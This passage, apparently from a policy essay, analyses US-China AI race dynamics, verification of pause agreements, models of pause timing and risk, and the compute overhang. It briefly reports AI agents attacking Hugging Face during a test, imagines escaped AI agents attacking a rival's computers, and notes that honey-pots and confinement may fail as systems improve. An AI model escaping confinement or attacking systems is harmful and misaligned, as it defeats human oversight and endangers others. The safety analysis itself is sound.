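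If these dangers are serious, a country that races alone also does badly. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country prefers to hold back if its rival will, which makes this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even verification that is far from perfect could be good enough.

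The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a country would have reason to hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were 10 or more, the country would have no reason to hold back, even if it were certain its rival would.

A government that thinks loss of control unlikely would place a high value on building superintelligence first. In a case Katzke and Futerman discuss, the United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds one, because a 10% risk of losing control is better than a 20% risk of a Chinese superintelligence.

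An agreement could lower the 20% chance that the rival builds, but the government would hold back only if that chance fell below its own estimate of the risk of losing control. A government that put that risk at 1% would build unless it was at least 99% sure that its rival would not, so verification would have to be nearly perfect.

The other two dangers narrow this gap, because they do not depend on losing control. If the same government also saw a 5% risk that its project would provoke a catastrophic war, it would need to be only 94% sure that its rival would hold back. But governments may consider such a war unlikely. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building an atomic bomb, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could cause the disaster the attacker feared. The danger of concentrated power will also matter little to leaders who already rule without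 effective checks, or who expect to control the system themselves.

Katzke and Futerman's argument should therefore persuade a government that already fears losing control of AI. For a government confident that it can keep control, evidence that AI systems are hard to control would do more to change its mind than a better theory of the race.

### How much winning would be worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two numbers in the table above. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Aligning AI with its developers' intentions would prevent only one of the five they list. People could still misuse an aligned system, for example, or start a war to stop a rival from getting one.

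They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone:

- A small advantage in AI might not be decisive. The winner might have to be many generations of systems ahead.
- Military strength depends partly on the number of drones and other weapons a country has, and factories take time to build them.
- A rival could steal the system. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level can stop the best-resourced states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.
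- A rival that expected to lose could sabotage or bomb the project.
- An intelligence explosion could give one country a huge lead, but it would also make it more likely that no country stayed in control.

Racing alone and mutual restraint are now both worth 3, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better, by 1 to 0, against a rival that races. A government with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. For such a government to hold back, mutual restraint has to be worth more than racing alone. Mutual restraint might be worth more, since they also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own and that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination.

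Their more persuasive argument, which the tables leave out, is that a country's choice influences its rival's. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join, and may cause the race it thought inevitable. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI between states. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many leading models for anyone to download.

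Rendall and colleagues found in October 2026 that China did not seem determined to race to superintelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the word "race" oversimplifies what the two countries want. It says Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to pursue lower costs and self-sufficiency in chips.

This is useful evidence about the Chinese government but not about Chinese companies. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model by early 2027. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai replied that it would not take that long. Companies trying to catch up could build a self-improving system even if neither government had decided to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it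 is certain its rival will race regardless.

States could also try to hold rivals back by threat. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, each country would disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. It would use covert sabotage and cyberattacks first, with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow the race for a while but could not stop progress permanently, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without the large data centres that make good targets. The scheme could also start a war if one government wrongly believed that another was about to finish a superintelligent system.

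### If only the United States slowed down

Safety rules strict enough to slow research raise the question of whether China would hold back too, but not every safety rule does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that it costs companies little to disclose their safety policies and test whether their models could attack infrastructure.

Chinese companies are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, according to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. If they couldn't follow American work closely, they would be about 13 to 14 months behind.

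The first estimate relies mainly on the research group Epoch AI, which compares when American and Chinese companies release similarly capable models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives almost the same figure, six and a half months. The second starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

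ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides distillation, they can copy methods that American companies have shown to work, buy training materials months later at a fraction of the price, and learn from stolen secrets. All of these depend on someone else going first, so if American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy and must do more of the expensive work themselves.

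The American lead may therefore be longer than the Chinese lag, which is only the time since American companies were where Chinese companies are now. ChinaTalk's estimates, taken at their midpoints, imply two limits for when China would draw level:

| What the United States does | If China kept its present pace | If China had to rely on its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |
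| Continues at half speed | 13 months | 27 months |
| Continues at three-quarters speed | 26 months | 54 months |

The true figure should be between the two columns. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing models, but they would have fewer new ones to learn from.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or on automated AI research would shorten their lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability requires multiplying computing power, so cuts would shorten the lead less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, American companies could give up half of their computing power and lose only a little over three months. Holding back finished models might not shorten the lead at all, because a six-month delay would also keep Chinese companies from copying those models for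 six months.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures:

- The evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, as ChinaTalk acknowledges.
- Release dates miss models that companies keep to themselves. ChinaTalk thinks that these add about two months to the American lead, but its main estimates seem to leave them out.
- Chinese companies seem to be closest in programming, which is also the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.
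- The table assumes steady progress. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a country that drew level could pull ahead quickly.

The lag is also changing. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Mint cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that such access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, its lag would grow by nearly three months under the scaling used above. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* describes possible delays at two developers. Zhipu's next major model was already late, and a person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about six months.

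American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If such measures work, China will fall further behind, but its progress will depend less on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would do less to slow China.

Staying ahead also does not by itself make a country safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to his earlier model of AI takeoff. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, but the follower has caught up by the end of the pause.

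Other kinds of restraint work less well. The 0.06% research share that was best for domestic companies would let a foreign rival overtake the leader after about 14 months. A ceiling on the leader's monthly hazard is worse than doing nothing and raises the chance of catastrophe to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when its system is already dangerous, and lets the rival's equally dangerous system catch up.

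### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

If both countries paused, they could wait longer without either overtaking the other. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 24 months, during which safety research continues, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. This assumes that the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger from both. If the other country's system remained dangerous until it completed its own takeoff, the chance would be 79%.

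Keeping such an agreement gets harder even if both countries obey it. Neither side's AI improves during the pause, so the gap between them looks the same. But computing power keeps growing, as in Gan's earlier model. A country that begins to cheat later has more chips to cheat with, and can reach the other's level sooner:

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower would need to catch up by cheating |
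|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Inspectors must discover a violation in time for the other country to respond. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race, which follows if inspectors catch the cheat in time. With these payoffs, cheating isn't worthwhile if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time. As the available time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to maintain that chance, and faster inspections cost more.

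In Gan's main example, this cost exceeds the countries' gains from the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Matching safety research in both countries would extend the limit to about 25 months by making the pause safer and so more valuable. A two-month delay in responding would shorten it to 11 months.

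Agreements between closer rivals are harder to keep. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in only 4.4 months by cheating at the start of the pause.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the 19-month figure is not a forecast. A 32% chance of detection also gives a state that cheats about a two in three chance of escaping detection, a risk that a government that feared domination would be unlikely to accept. The model counts being overtaken during the pause as a defeat, even though the original leader still completes its takeoff first in Gan's simulation.

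The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow. A possible remedy is an agreement that freezes the number of chips as well as the research, so that a later violator would have no more computing power than an earlier one. Better algorithms could still shorten the time.

Whether rival states can hold back matters for the longer pauses that some people advocate. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China stop frontier AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

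### What inspectors would have to see

Plan A includes the main elements of a verification system. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers would train models only in audited centres. Research would also be open to scrutiny.

Large data centres are the easiest part to check. Katzke and Futerman note that a superintelligence project would currently need enormous ones, which satellites can see. Counting chips is harder, because a country could hide some or buy them through intermediaries.

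Inspectors must also know what the chips are doing. They can compare the computing work that an operator reports with what its chips could have done, and look for unexplained work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines complications such as chips that repeat the same operation, hidden backdoors in hardware, and models that give slightly different answers when an inspector reruns them. It also considers how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. The stakes would be high enough that states might try hard to cheat, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

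Recursive self-improvement makes it harder to verify that a rival is holding back. If AI systems do most of the research, a country could use thousands of copies of an existing model to design the next one. From outside, the data centre running them might look like one serving customers. Inspectors would need to know what the copies were working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new model.

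Governments may refuse inspections that reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that can prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Inspections work best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and neither the armed forces nor the economy relies on it. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project meets both conditions, but that AI in general does not. Their view of such a project is reasonable if it is separate from ordinary business, but less convincing when companies develop their most advanced models for sale and also use them for research.

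### One treaty that held and one that failed

The START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, shows that rivals can verify limits on each other's weapons. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, and 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data, watched each other by satellite and sent inspectors to each other's bases. Russia took over the Soviet obligations, both countries met the limits by the end of 2001, and the treaty expired in 2009.

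The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which followed the American renunciation of biological weapons that Joy later cited as a model, had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly behind the front of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Many other countries kept to the convention, but one secret programme would be enough to defeat an agreement on AI if building AGI first gave a state a decisive advantage.

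Some conditions that helped START would also apply to AI. Only a few countries could now build the most advanced systems, and large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide. Both governments might also come to fear an uncontrolled race, as they feared nuclear war.

Two other conditions that helped START work are missing for AI. Under START, each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by hiding a few missiles. A hidden advance in AI, however, might lead to further advances until the lead was decisive. START also limited weapons that had no civilian use, whereas in AI research, as in biology, the same laboratory can do useful and forbidden work with the same equipment. An agreement on AI would therefore need inspections at least as intrusive as START's, in places more like those where the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons.

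### A proposed treaty and the actual dialogue

The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous progress until AI development can continue safely. The agreement would limit the scale of training and ban research that moved towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

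The proposal would ban the second kind of research to guard against hidden algorithmic progress. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model on a few scattered chips, counting chips in large data centres would no longer be enough. But a ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on training, and it would require governments to decide which ideas scientists may pursue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

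The two governments have agreed to far more modest measures. In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on superintelligence that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to create a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them.

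Neither report mentions inspections, penalties, or limits on computing power or research. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent said the two countries would keep competing.

A warning channel between rival governments could prevent some disasters. If one country's AI agents escaped and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning might stop the victim from treating the attack as an act of war. Sharing test methods could also help the two governments reach similar conclusions about how dangerous a system is, which they would need to do before agreeing on when to stop. But the channel depends on what each government chooses to report, so it would not reveal a project that either wanted to hide.

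## What extra time is worth

Even if companies and governments could slow down, doing so would lower the risk only if people used the extra months to make later AI systems safer, and if those months were not too dangerous themselves.

### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition, so it grows with the time spent in that condition. A step risk comes from making a particular advance, and its size doesn't depend directly on how long the advance takes. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that the philosopher Toby Ord calls the second kind "transition risk".

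Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease could die on any day, which is a state risk, while the operation that might cure the disease is a step risk. Waiting prolongs the patient's exposure to the state risk, and it makes the operation safer only if surgeons are improving.

With AI, the step risk comes from building a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. The state risks are the ones people face while they wait. They include disease, war and pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might reduce, and the danger from AI systems already in use. Delay prolongs the state risks, and it lowers the step risk only if researchers learn something in that time that makes the step safer.

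### A year's pause in numbers

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both kinds of risk into one equation. It covers the same takeoff period as his models of racing companies and countries, which lasts 18 months at full speed:

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

- *F* is the capability of the best system. It runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end.
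- *h*(*F*) is the state risk, the monthly hazard of having a system with that capability in the world.
- *k*(*F*) × *v* is the step risk. *k* is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and *v* is the number of units gained per month. A developer that advances twice as fast has twice the step hazard for half as long, so its total step risk stays the same.
- e^(−*S*) is the protection from safety knowledge, *S*. Whenever *S* grows by 0.69, both risks halve.

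The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which means a 75% chance. Gan assumes that half of this is state risk and that three quarters of it falls in the last three months.

Suppose the developer stops improving its systems for 12 months at the start of the takeoff, while safety research continues to add 0.086 to *S* each month. In this example, computing power does not grow during the pause.

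1. After 12 months, *S* is higher by 1.03. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.
2. The hazard of the takeoff itself falls from 1.39 to 0.49.
3. The existing system remains in use during the pause. It is not very dangerous yet, so this adds only about 0.02.
4. The total is 0.51, which means a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project estimated the 40% for a policy other than a pause, in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated that policy as a 12-month pause and chose 0.086 to make the pause produce 40%, so the 40% is not a finding about pauses. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the hazard.

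A lot depends on this unknown. If safety knowledge grew half as fast and the full-speed hazard were still 1.39, a year's pause would leave a 57% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%. Gan's equation gives these results for other pauses at the start of the takeoff:

| Length of pause | No safety progress | Knowledge grows by 0.043 a month | Knowledge grows by 0.086 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 74% | 72% |
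| 1 year | 76% | 57% | 40% |
| 2 years | 76% | 41% | 18% |
| 5 years | 78% | 14% | 3% |

The calculation probably overstates the value of longer pauses, because it assumes that safety researchers never run out of easy discoveries.

The result also depends on how the developer uses the computing power freed from capability research. If it gives all its computing power to customers, safety learning in Gan's model runs at half its usual rate, and a year's pause again leaves a 57% chance. If it moves the research computers to safety work, learning runs about twice as fast as usual and the chance falls to 15%. A law that required a pause without regulating how companies used it could miss most of the benefit.

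Slowing down can do harm. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, stretching the takeoff to 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to each dangerous system for longer.

The starting point of 75% is also disputed. Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, assuming that the year's pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 10%. This gain of 15 percentage points is smaller than the original 35, but still large for a single year.

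### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government that wanted to slow AI development might make two promises. One is a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard in any month, and which the AI Futures Project suggests setting at 1% a month for each company. The other is a development deadline, which limits how long any advance can be delayed, so that a foreign rival does not take the lead. The deadline would allow about a year of delay, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead.

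Gan asks whether a government can promise both before it knows how productive safety research is. He caps the combined hazard from three companies at about 4.9% a month. If researchers had no safety knowledge, the most capable system in the model would have a hazard 57 times that cap, even if nobody were trying to improve the system. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the cap. With every computer working on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumed, so reaching the cap would take at least about 17 months.

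The deadline allows 30 months, the usual 18 plus an extra 12. That is enough at the assumed productivity, but if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the deadline is too short and no rule could let a government keep both promises.

This minimum leaves no computers for building the system, so Gan also looks for a practical plan. In this plan, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety and then develops AI at the original speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The plan fulfills both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

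Under this plan, customers would get no AI services for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of those services over five years. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumed, a gentler plan with seven and a half months of initial safety work would meet both limits, and customers would lose only 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses from a slowdown and make it easier to justify.

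A government that can keep only one commitment must choose whether to leave the delay or the risk uncertain. If it sets a ceiling on risk, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If it instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, it knows when each advance will arrive but not how dangerous it will be.

Gan compared these policies under ten sets of assumptions. A pause that moved research computers to safety work lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. The ceiling lowered it by as much as 74 points but raised it by 24 in one case. This happened because the ceiling, as in his model of two countries, slows developers only once their systems are already dangerous.

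A ceiling on the monthly hazard also offers less protection than the figure suggests. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. The risk in Gan's simulations is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. But a government that wanted to limit the total risk would do better to cap it directly than to cap the monthly hazard.

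### When a month is worth most

The value of a month's delay is what researchers learn in that month, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of living with the current system for another month. At the start of Gan's takeoff, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or a reduction of about 0.117 in cumulative hazard. The value falls later because less hazard lies ahead and the current system is more dangerous. By about month 16 of 18, a month's delay adds more risk than it removes.

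This calculation favours delay at the very beginning, but it assumes that researchers learn as much from weak systems as from strong ones, which many people doubt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive anyone, so slowing down to study their alignment would have taught researchers little about stronger systems.

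He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express, his plan is for companies to use the time to improve their operations, align their models better, work out what happens inside them and test them more thoroughly.

Researchers can keep studying existing models during a pause, and they rarely exhaust what they could learn from one generation before the next arrives. They still can't study deception in a system that is unable to deceive. A six-month pause in 2023 would probably have been more wasteful than harmful, since the systems of the time posed little danger. Amodei's argument is also not enough to decide when to pause. Next year's models will be more informative than this year's, so the same reasoning would always favour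 delaying the pause a little longer, unless one also considers how dangerous those models will be.

In Gan's model, if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time for a year's pause is still the start. If half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless for later systems, the best time moves to about month 9. A pause then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start, so pausing somewhat too early adds little risk in this example.

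Bostrom prefers a much later pause, and summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then examine the actual system and use it as an assistant. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years at that stage. In some, it is even worth speeding up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

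The two models give different results because Bostrom and Gan make different assumptions about when AI becomes dangerous. In his main calculations, Bostrom assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe only once people launch it, so an AGI kept in a laboratory adds no danger. Gan assumes that a system that capable is already the largest source of hazard before launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which is evidence for Gan's assumption. Bostrom does mention that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, and he finds that this would shorten the best pause.

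A late pause is also harder to carry out, because developers would have to stop when they were closest to AGI. Models of races between companies suggest that this is when they are least willing to stop. Someone who expects a late pause to fail has a reason to prefer an earlier one, even if safety research would be less productive then.

Bostrom also models a developer that tests its system repeatedly instead of fixing a launch date in advance, launching sooner if the system passes and waiting longer if it fails. This does better than a fixed delay, provided the tests are informative and the developer acts on the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, similarly favours a check before each new stage of development over a single long pause.

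### The overhang

According to the overhang objection, chips would keep improving during a pause in AI research. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had built up, and AI would leap ahead faster than people could adapt. If computing power doubles every six months, developers would have four times as much after a one-year pause and about a thousand times as much after a five-year pause.

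AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for such a leap. The restriction has to end suddenly, because governments lift it or someone evades it, and developers have to be able to catch up on most of the progress they missed. A government could prevent a sudden end by lifting the restriction gradually. In Gan's plan, for example, the developer gives a smaller share of its computing power to capability research after the pause, so progress resumes at its original speed. This remedy fails if an international agreement collapses and everyone starts racing at once.

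History offers little support for the objection. The post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* answers "No". The closest cases raised in its discussion are land speed records, which partly caught up after an interruption, and perhaps the American navy between the world wars. These comparisons are imperfect because work on most technologies stops when people lose interest, whereas chip makers would keep improving their products for existing AI services and other customers.

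Gan finds that an overhang could even help slightly. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer then has more computing power and spends less time at each dangerous level. But he assumes that advancing twice as fast is only twice as hazardous per month. People who worry about an overhang believe sudden leaps are much more dangerous than that. If they are right, the pause could raise the chance of catastrophe instead.

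Even a real overhang would not show that racing is safer. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls racing ahead to avoid an overhang "suicidal", arguing that people are too far from knowing how to align the resulting systems. Gradual progress gives people time to adapt, but that time is little use unless they learn to control the systems before the most dangerous ones arrive.

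### Careless rivals and concentrated power

A pause gives developers who ignore it time to catch up, and controlling chips limits this only temporarily. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the level where the leader stopped in just over two years, and one with a hundredth would reach it in about four and a half.

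These times could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, or shorter, because AI is starting to help with the research. Carlsmith concludes that a pause of a few years is much more realistic than one of several decades. He also thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research, so the objection counts more against very long pauses than against restraint in general. Governments may also have difficulty enforcing a pause or other restraints.

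Carlsmith is most concerned about the concentration of power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft that others make. Rival countries have no such neutral body, and inspections to judge whether a new system is safe would again risk revealing secrets. That could push countries towards one shared project, or towards letting the strongest country impose the rules. In either case, a few people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

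The possibility that a pause could concentrate power is a serious objection to a worldwide pause, but it hardly applies to a company that holds back its own model or to an ordinary national law. A race could also concentrate power, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving the rules an expiry date. Societies could also use the extra time to prepare checks on whoever ends up controlling AI.

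### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. Bostrom compares the 40 or so years that people alive today have left on average with the roughly 1,400 they could expect if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, because 40 is about 3% of 1,400.

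That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If people can also build it later, the best time to build it depends mainly on how fast the risk is falling. Bostrom assumes a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. If the current risk from AI is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it lowers that risk by at least 2 percentage points. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress soon ends the danger and negligible progress usually gives little reason to wait.

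Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high, because only about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies almost the same rate. Carlsmith's figure is better for a short delay, although the death rate among people now alive would rise as they grew older. Using 0.75% lowers the improvement needed to justify another year of delay from 2 percentage points to about 0.6.

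Bostrom also leaves out people who are not yet born. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that a complete judgment would have to consider other important factors, and that he had set aside the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. Carlsmith regards ignoring future people as a glaring omission. If their interests dominate, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation first. He puts that chance at about 0.1% a year. Another year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by just over 0.1 percentage points.

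These thresholds are far smaller than the effect of a pause in Gan's model, where the first year lowers the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points, or by 18 if safety research is half as productive. If the danger is anywhere near that large, postponed benefits are a weak objection to a delay of a year or two. They are a much stronger objection to waiting for near certainty of safety, because once the risk from AI is down to 1%, another year can lower it by at most one point, and probably by far less.

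People will also disagree about when to stop waiting, because they have different things to lose. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do. Binder finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Safety research might therefore lead some developers to launch earlier instead of making the launch safer.

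### How much delay is enough

Amodei writes that people can make the risks from AI "very small" with the right choices, and he hopes an extra year or two would achieve much of that reduction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work.

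The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement. He wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he thinks American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

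Part of the disagreement is about the goal. In the table above, a one-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 18%. Either would be a great reduction, as Amodei hopes, but the remaining risk would not be very small. The rest of the disagreement is about how productive safety research will be, and neither side offers a measurement. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that care and competence will also be enough for future ones.

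The time needed also depends on the plan. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the safety research can hope to finish sooner than someone who relies on people. Yudkowsky and Soares would use a pause to create more intelligent humans, who would then work on alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains, longer than he thinks a pause is likely to last.

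The measures that Amodei has proposed or adopted would provide far less than a year. Lifland estimates how much they would delay two milestones, full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model for AI research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
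| Anthropic's 14-day version, if it applied throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model has even less effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by an estimated two or three days because the company's other research continues. He thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

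The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström previously compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the lower speed to 85 and says that the driver should stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic would need six more generations of models to reach the dangerous capability level, so waiting 14 days per generation would add only 84 days.

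Lifland is less dismissive. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique before stricter limits are needed. But even the 90-day version would delay the later milestone by only about five months, less than half the shortest delay that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

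## Whether safety mechanisms can be ready in time

Premise 4 is that researchers can find safety mechanisms before anyone builds a self-improving system, and premise 3 is that adding them afterwards would be hard or impossible.

### What a self-improving system demands

A company that sells a chatbot can manage with imperfect safety mechanisms. If users find a trick that makes the chatbot give dangerous advice, engineers can study the trick and block it, and they can start again when the next model arrives. A mechanism for a self-improving system has to do more:

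- It must keep working as the system becomes more capable. A honey-pot catches a system that can't tell bait from a real opportunity, and confinement holds one that can't find the flaw in the software. Both may fail as soon as the system improves.
- It must carry over to successors that the system helps to design. Training a model to be honest changes only that model. If it then prepares the training data for its successor, people need some reason to think that the successor will be honest too.
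- People who understand less than the system does must be able to check that the mechanism works. This is hardest if the system invented the mechanism.

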